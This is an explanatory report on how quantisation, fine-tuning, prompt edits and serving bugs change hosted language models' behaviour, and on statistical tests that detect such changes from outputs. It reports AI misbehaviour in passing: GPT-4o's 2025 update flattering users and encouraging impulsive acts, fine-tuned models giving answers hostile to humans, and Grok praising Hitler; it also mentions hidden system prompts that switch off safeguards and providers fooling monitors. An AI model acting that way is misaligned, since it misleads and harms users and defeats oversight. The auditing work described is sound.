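The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much quantisation harms safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) found higher safety risks in both 8-bit and 4-bit copies, with little loss of usefulness. The damage depended heavily on the text fed into the model during quantisation, though some methods use none.

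Damage can also be uneven across topics and languages. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that quantisation weakened the safeguards of Qwen3-4B and worsened its bias, while its truthfulness stayed more stable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that safety generally declined, especially on non-English prompts and most of all on Korean ones. If the retailer quantised its model further and repeated only the English attempts of 1 March, it could miss a problem in Portuguese. Kadadekar's tests can't rule out such a problem, because they covered neither leaks of private data nor non-English prompts.

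### A few training examples

Unlike quantisation, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and the change can spread well beyond the intended task. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary training data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time.

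Much smaller amounts of training can also be detected from a model's outputs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, trained five open models on everyday conversations, one conversation at a time. After a single step, they could detect a shift in the probabilities for the first token of each model's reply to the letter "x". They had more trouble detecting LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. A file hash changes just as reliably in either case, so it is the more sensitive detector here, but it doesn't show how large the change is.

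On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using. The update led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training adjustments had combined to cause the problem, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

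The weights were therefore the layer that changed. The public name remained GPT-4o, so anyone who had tested the model a few days before could not tell whether the results were still valid, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out. A hash of the weights would have changed on the first day, but outsiders had no such hash to check.

### Prompts and settings

A system prompt is tiny compared with the weights, but the model processes it before every reply, so changing it can change the model's behaviour without new weights. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 that involved a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In February, the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought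 up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Hitler.

A later Grok case is harder to assign to a layer. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States responded. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to stop them.

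Anthropic ran into similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made the product worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released code that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an idle hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it had made its own edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
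- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. It removed the line on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, saw no decline.

Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models examined. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's own staff were using different builds of the product from the public, which helped to hide the faults. It also describes a user's audit of 6,852 session files. The user, Stella Laurenzo, found that Claude had shifted from studying code before acting to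 editing it straight away, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

The 3% drop in coding quality shows that a sensible-looking instruction about length can affect something else, and that a narrow test suite can miss the effect. It doesn't measure how a prompt edit affects refusals or leaks. The retailer's April instruction to be more forthcoming about deliveries is much more closely related to the property in its attestation. Chat templates need the same care, as Hugging Face's example of the wrong markers showed.

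### The same files, different answers

A model can answer the same question differently even if nobody edits anything, because the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. If it adds another 4, it gets 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

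Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It sent the request 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the software always picked the most likely token. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The lab then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

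Few companies serve customers this way, because it is slow. In the lab's own speed test, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown: when just one of 11 simultaneous requests required batch-invariant kernels, the whole server slowed from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

Most of these differences affect only wording, but some affect safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. An automated scorer's verdict changed on 0.51% of safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be genuine, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%. Across a wider set of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% on automated scoring alone. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases, 22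 changed verdict on a standard server and none did with batch-invariant kernels.

At 0.16%, about three of the evaluator's 2,000 verdicts could differ between light and heavy traffic. Larger models may behave differently. The variation with traffic was already present on 1 March, so it is part of the attested behaviour as long as the evaluator tested under realistic traffic. If the evaluator sent the attempts one at a time to an idle server, the result applies to conditions that customers rarely meet. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals at the batch setting used in production.

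### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A fault in the serving system can degrade a model's answers far more than rounding can. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs outside the models themselves made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first bug appeared on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, and some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread requests across servers, and the share began to rise, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

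Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of messages sent to the wrong type also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator who tested the same model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

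The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the reply, and some got code with obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug appeared when engineers tried to fix an older one. Claude's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped altogether. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which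 had been hiding another error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method could give badly wrong answers, but only with certain combinations of batch size and model configuration. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the outcome could also change depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Its account covers answer quality but gives no figures on refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety finding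 about Sonnet 4 would have failed during those weeks.

### How much a hash alarm proves

Re-sharding a model's weights can change the file hashes without changing its behaviour, so a hash alarm is not sufficient evidence of changed behaviour. Whether behaviour can change without an alarm depends on what the operator hashes.

| Cause of the changed behaviour | Do the weights' hashes change? | What an operator must hash to get an alarm |
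|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Weights |
| Grok incidents, 2025 | No | System prompt |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, 2026 | No | Default settings |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | No | Product code |
| Claude's faulty token selection, 2025 | No | Serving code and its settings |
| Claude's misdirected requests, 2025 | No | Routing rules |
| Varying batch size | No | Nothing would work |

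An operator who hashed only the weights would have had an alarm in one of these seven cases, and one who hashed every file in the right-hand column would have had an alarm in six. But a company that updates its serving code every day would also get an alarm every day. Anthropic's engineers deployed the faulty code themselves and knew the dates, but they had no good way to connect the complaints to any particular change, and another alarm would not have helped them do so.

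The retailer is in a better position, because it changes its files only occasionally and can look into each alarm. It should add its serving code and start-up options to the manifest. If all the hashes then match and the traffic resembles that of 1 March, the retailer has good reason to expect the same rate of leaks on the same 2,000 attempts. If a hash differs, the retailer knows which file to examine, but it must test the assistant's answers to find out whether the assistant leaks more.

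## How can a change in a hosted model be detected from its outputs alone?

A company that rents its model has no weights file to hash. Suppose the retailer had paid a provider for a model by name instead of running one itself, and sent every request to an endpoint, the address where the provider offers that model. It would see only the text that came back, sometimes with a few numbers attached. But it could save the answers to a fixed set of prompts on 1 March, send the same prompts again in June, and compare the two sets of answers.

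An unchanged model also gives varying answers, so a difference between the two sets proves nothing by itself. Let P be the distribution of replies to those prompts on 1 March and Q the distribution in June. The retailer has samples from each and must decide between two hypotheses:

- H₀: P = Q, so nothing has changed.
- H₁: P ≠ Q, so something has.

Statisticians call detecting a change from outputs a two-sample problem. Repeating the evaluator's 2,000 leak attempts is also a two-sample test, but it records only whether each reply leaked an address, and 14 leaks against 6 were too few to detect a change. A test that uses the whole reply, or the probabilities behind it, can detect a change with a few hundred short requests or even a dozen, but it cannot show whether the model now leaks more addresses.

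Testers can also use the same tests to check whether a provider is serving the model it names. They then take the baseline from a trusted copy, such as the published weights running on their own machine, instead of from the endpoint's earlier outputs.

In either case, the retailer should send its test prompts directly to the provider's endpoint rather than through its own assistant. The assistant's system prompt includes the date, and its help pages change every night, so its answers could differ from the baseline even if the provider had changed nothing.

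### Repeating a benchmark

The obvious approach is to give the model the same tests at intervals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They found shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour over several months, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) recount in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. OpenAI had labelled the versions as different, so the changes were not silent, but the paper made many people aware that the model behind a familiar product name could change.

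Benchmarks are expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. A benchmark score also discards most of the evidence of a change, because newly wrong and newly right answers cancel out.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies themselves. Their method starts from a measure of how similar two replies to the same prompt are. They count the positions at which both replies have the same token:

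k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

This is called the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the baseline, z and z′ are two later replies, and E is the average. If nothing has changed, a baseline reply resembles a later reply as much as it resembles another baseline reply, and the three terms cancel. If the model has changed, replies from different dates usually resemble each other less than replies from the same date do, and the result is positive.

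Suppose the retailer asks when an order will arrive and, for simplicity, treats each word as a token. The two replies from March are "Your order ships today" and "Your order ships tomorrow", which agree at three positions. The two from June are "The order ships today" and "The order leaves today", which also agree at three. The four pairs that combine a March reply with a June reply agree at 3, 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 2. The estimate is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

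The retailer can use a permutation test to find out whether 2 is a large value. The test pools the four replies, ignores their dates, splits them into two pairs in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. If the date made no difference, the true split should look like any other. Of the three possible splits, the true one gives 2 and the other two give −1. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the true one's, here 1/3, which is far too high to report a change. With hundreds of replies, a real change can produce a very small p-value, but there are too many splits to try them all, so the program tries a random selection.

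Language models rarely repeat a reply word for word, so a kernel that counts only identical replies may find no matches in a small sample. The Hamming kernel also counts partial agreement, which makes it more useful with few replies. However, it can miss some changes, because two different distributions can have an MMD of exactly zero under this kernel.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They asked five open models from the Llama and Mistral families to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per reply. The altered versions had rounded weights or a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognise it later. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 in all, the test's median power, meaning its probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% at the 5% significance level.

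The test's power was much lower than the median when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a mild form of rounding. It was better at detecting fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. Complete replacement of the model was the easiest change to detect. The test caught every swap except those between some pairs of Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

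In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each of Fireworks's and Replicate's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters the outputs.

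These results are now dated, and they describe differences from a reference copy rather than changes over time. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the four companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and notes that no provider saw the results before publication. Its lasting contribution is the method, which requires only text from the provider. The most expensive single audit, of Azure's Llama 3 70B, cost $0.93.

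### One reply per prompt

Sending the same 25 snippets ten times each produces a pattern that a dishonest provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the provider only once and repeating it on a local copy of the model instead.

For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the provider and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in a reply, the local copy ranks every possible token from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it used, so a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The provider's reply is then ranked by the fraction of local replies it outscores, with ties broken at random. If it scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37.

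If the provider is running the same model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The ranks from 100 prompts should then be spread evenly. If they bunch together, for example because the provider's model picks unlikely tokens more often, the test indicates a difference. It measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and evenly spaced ones.

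Zhu and colleagues also tested the case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They raised the share of substituted requests from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power across that range, so a score near 1 means the test detects substitution even when it is rare. For hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's safeguards, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the MMD test between 0.75 and 0.82. For 4-bit copies of three models, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64, again higher than the MMD test. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, both tests scored below 0.1, little better than their false-alarm rate.

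A trial on live providers showed a weakness of comparing text position by position. The MMD test detected a difference every time for Mistral on Hugging Face's service, while the rank test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%.

The rank test works only if the tester can run the genuine model, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. *API-TAIL* (2026) has the same requirement but removes much of the local work, because it scores the provider's replies under the claimed model without generating reference replies for every prompt.

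### Log-probabilities

Some providers will return logprobs, the logarithms of the model's few highest next-token probabilities, along with the text. Twenty logprobs for a token show how close the alternatives were in probability, which the token alone does not show.

Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its logprobs. The numbers wobble from one request to the next, because the server's batch size and hardware vary. The method therefore treats each logprob as a random quantity and compares averages. Let āᵢ be the average logprob of token i over N requests in the baseline, b̄ᵢ the average over N later requests, and n the number of different tokens seen. The statistic is

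S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.52, −1.20 and −3.10 at baseline, and −0.60, −1.05 and −3.30 later. The absolute differences are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.20, so S, their mean, is about 0.14. A permutation test then checks whether ordinary variation could have produced that value. If a token is missing from a response because it fell outside the top 20, the method uses the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.

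To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model through fine-tuning, training a small adapter, deleting weights and adding random noise. The versions range from barely changed to badly damaged. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 versions.

A test's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a comparison in which the model changed than to one in which it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra exam and 0.670 for the MMD test. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the exam may be nearly as good on average. But logprob tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas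 the exam required the deletion of one in 16 and the MMD test half of all weights.

The methods also differ greatly in cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling every hour for a year would cost $332 with the exam, $146 with the MMD test and $0.14 with logprob tracking. The logprob price covers only one request an hour. The benchmark used ten requests for each side of a comparison, so at that rate a tester would need ten hours to collect enough for one test.

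The main drawback of using logprobs is limited access to them. In 2025, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned logprobs.

### Questions on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, from an overlapping team, that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. The method, called black-box border input tracking (B3IT), searches for border inputs, which are prompts to which the model has two equally likely first tokens.

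A near-tie is useful because a low temperature exaggerates small differences. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the software turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap g, its probability at temperature T is

Pr(first token) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the two tokens are tied, g is 0 and each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights puts the first token ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, a difference that would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to return each token about half the time now almost always returns the first.

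Most prompts don't reveal a small change in the model. If the top token's logit leads the next one's by 2 before the update and by 1.99 after it, then at a low temperature the software picks the top token every time on both dates, so the output stays the same.

The paper proves a general version of this. How well any test can detect a small change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which one can write as

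SNR² = Var(δ) / T²

where δ is the amount by which the change moves each token's logit, and the variance is taken over the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If one token leads, its probability approaches 1 as T falls, and the variance shrinks faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. If two or more are tied, the variance stays above zero for almost every possible change, and dividing it by T² makes the ratio grow without limit.

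Exact ties are common, although they should be almost impossible. The researchers attribute this to rounding inside the model and variation between requests. To find border inputs, they send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep any that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering.

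The basic test compares the sets of tokens seen on the two dates and reports a change if either set contains a token that the other lacks. Let k be the number of tied tokens, n₁ the number of baseline samples and n₂ the number of later ones. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

Each term limits the probability that some tied token fails to turn up in one of the samples. If there has been a change, and the two dates have s tokens in common out of k₁ before and k₂ after, the probability of missing it is at most

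(s/k₁)^n₁ × (s/k₂)^n₂

If a prompt has two tied tokens and is sampled ten times on each date, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If an update breaks the tie, the test misses it only when all ten baseline samples were the surviving token, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

Taking ten samples every hour requires many samples over time, so the researchers use 50 for the baseline and only three for each later check. The baseline term is then negligible, but the later-check term is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is the probability that three coin tosses all land the same way.

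Adding more prompts under the same rule would cause more false alarms. If each of five independent prompts has a 25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 76%. The researchers instead measure the total variation between the old and new answers for each prompt and average it over five prompts. With two tied tokens and an even baseline, three identical answers give a total variation of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. If the alarm requires an average of 0.5, an unchanged model triggers it only when all five prompts give three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

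These figures assume that each request is an independent, even draw, which may not be true when a tie comes from variation in batch size. Three requests sent to a quiet server within the same second could easily get the same answer, so a tester should spread them out over time.

On an extended version of TinyChange, with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The MMD test, which the researchers improved by running it at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

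| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the provider per test | Reported cost | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250, of up to 50 tokens each | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year hourly | 77.4% median power against rounding and watermarks; AUC 0.67 on TinyChange |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100, of up to 30 tokens each | Not given | Good on hidden jailbreak prompts, moderate on 4-bit copies, poor on most 8-bit copies |
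| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10, of one token each | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange, five models |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero, and prompts with near-ties | 15, of one token each | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | AUC 0.90 on TinyChange, nine models |

The two cheapest methods differ less in cost than their prices suggest, because B3IT's price covers 15 times as many requests. Logprobs are the better choice for a retailer whose provider returns them, and border inputs are the best value otherwise. But both teams tested their methods on small models, because TinyChange requires access to the weights.

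Evidence on current large models comes from a test for a coarser kind of change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, which are resellers that pass customers' requests on to model providers. It tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking them to choose a letter, number or colour from a short list. Each model picks some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models.

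With five such questions and 50 answers to each, the researchers could distinguish every pair of models on average, including pairs from the same family. For each of the four models whose costs they examined, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to build the baseline. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same idea with one-token answers. Replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than one step of fine-tuning, so these results do not show that an audit at these prices can detect a small update to GPT-6 Sol.

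### How often do hosted models change?

Logprob tracking is cheap enough to run at scale. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Because they had no list of real changes to check against, they used a strict alarm rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7.

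| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
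| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Endpoints averaged about one suspected change every 14 months, but all 37 changes fell on 29 endpoints, and the other 160 had none. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, though their users might expect the most stability because the weights are public and fixed.

Most of the provider figures rest on a few events. OpenAI's zero is more informative than DeepSeek's because it covers 6.9 endpoint-years, but if changes occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Because their rule was strict, the researchers would also have missed most small updates, including the single fine-tuning steps that their method can detect in the laboratory.

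The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore have no confirmation that any of the suspected changes occurred.

In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted only persistent changes, in which the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. Eight changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference does not show that changes have become more frequent.

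At least one of the eight alarms reflected a real change. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. Two of the other alarms were for a version of DeepSeek V3 at other providers, and came around the time that Together AI replaced the same model with its successor.

Monitoring can detect changes far more often at one provider than at another, even for the same model. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in November 2025. Their system builds each fingerprint by sending 800 short requests and converting the replies into vectors, then measures the distance between fingerprints taken at different times. Nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm at the provider DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot, the company that made the model.

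An endpoint that triggers an alarm every few hours may be sending requests to machines with different settings, so that its behaviour keeps changing. It is probably not getting a new model each time. An attestation for the endpoint would have to cover all of these machines, and a test on one afternoon might sample only some of them.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

All of these methods detect a difference in outputs, which can have many causes. In December 2025 Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to different hardware. In the logprob study, one alarm came from a Chutes endpoint where the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokeniser.

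Changing a model's settings can also make it look like a different model. When Miao and colleagues changed only the system prompt or the sampling settings, their test often reported a mismatch, and for some models even a minor change was enough. Such a mismatch would be wrong as evidence of fraud by a reseller, but it may be useful to the retailer, because a new hidden system prompt could affect leaks as much as new weights could.

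The size of a change is also a poor guide to its cause. In Leshin and colleagues' controlled trials, switching the serving software and changing the model both set off the alarm at the next fingerprint. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The trials took fingerprints hourly, so the drop would have gone undetected for about 18 hours.

An alarm is a reason to ask the provider what happened and to repeat the leak attempts, since only repeating those attempts can show whether the safety finding still holds. The retailer must also keep the fingerprint from 1 March, because Leshin and colleagues' system, like DefenseClaw, replaces its baseline after every alarm. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level will raise more than one a day on average, even if the model hasn't changed.

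### What the tests can miss

The cheapest methods look only at the first token of a reply, so they would miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a provider making its model end its answers sooner at busy times. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most updates affect all of a model's calculations.

Models that reason before they answer are a bigger difficulty. Their first token is part of the reasoning, which some providers hide. In the border-input study, the researchers switched the reasoning off where they could and otherwise read its first word. They could do neither at two endpoints, both for OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's cloud service. Miao and colleagues also switched reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level available.

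A baseline built this way describes the model in a mode that customers may not use. It could miss a change in the default reasoning effort, such as the reduction Anthropic made in Claude Code in March 2026, because the test request sets its own effort level. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a method for auditing reasoning effort.

Providers can also make short tests more expensive, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. If the model generated all 16, a year of hourly logprob requests would cost about $1.70 instead of $0.14. That is still cheap, but a much higher minimum would remove most of the method's advantage.

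A fault that affects few requests can escape any test based on a small sample. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests. A test of 250 requests would have included about two misrouted ones, too few to shift the distribution of outputs noticeably.

A provider could easily hide a change from a monitor that sends the letter "x" at the same minute of every hour, because those requests are simple to recognise. It could send them to the old model, or store the old model's answers and return them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous reseller.

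Of these methods, testing with natural prompts is the best defence against a provider that answers tests with the old model. If the provider cannot tell a test from a customer's question, it has to serve the old model to everyone or risk detection. The rank test and *API-TAIL* both work with ordinary questions sent once each, but they need the model's weights. A retailer that rents a closed model has to use repeated prompts instead. It can at least send them at irregular times, from more than one account, and mixed in with its customers' own requests.

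## Can a version name be trusted, and what would prove which model is answering?

A retailer that rents its model would need much less outside testing if it could rely on the provider's labels. Many providers sell dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and say that each name will keep referring to the same model. OpenAI has also attached a short code called system_fingerprint to its replies. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the code represents the backend configuration the model runs on, and developers can use it to detect changes to that configuration.

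### A code that keeps changing

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could identify a system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in runs of 100 requests, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. Every request came from the same account and internet address, so only the date varied. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

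| Model name | Share of replies with the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the name whose codes varied least, two replies picked at random from the two months would carry different codes at least 81% of the time. An engineer who treated every new code as a new model would get almost constant alarms.

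Because the request never varied, the differences must have come from OpenAI's side, where the weights, the serving software, the hardware or the routing could have changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the code, so an outsider cannot tell which. A large fleet of servers, updated a few at a time, would produce many codes even if every machine held the same weights.

OpenAI documents gpt-4o as another name for the August 2024 snapshot, and 121 of that snapshot's 129 codes also appeared under gpt-4o. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other name. The code therefore seems to depend partly on which snapshot is answering, but it doesn't show whether a snapshot's weights stayed the same.

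Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names refers stably enough to one configuration. But they define instability as requiring materially different configurations, and system_fingerprint doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Their study shows that system_fingerprint can't prove a name is stable, but it doesn't show that the models changed. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints hourly in 2025, none raised an alarm. That fits small differences between servers better than frequent changes to the weights, although their strict alarm rule would have missed minor updates.

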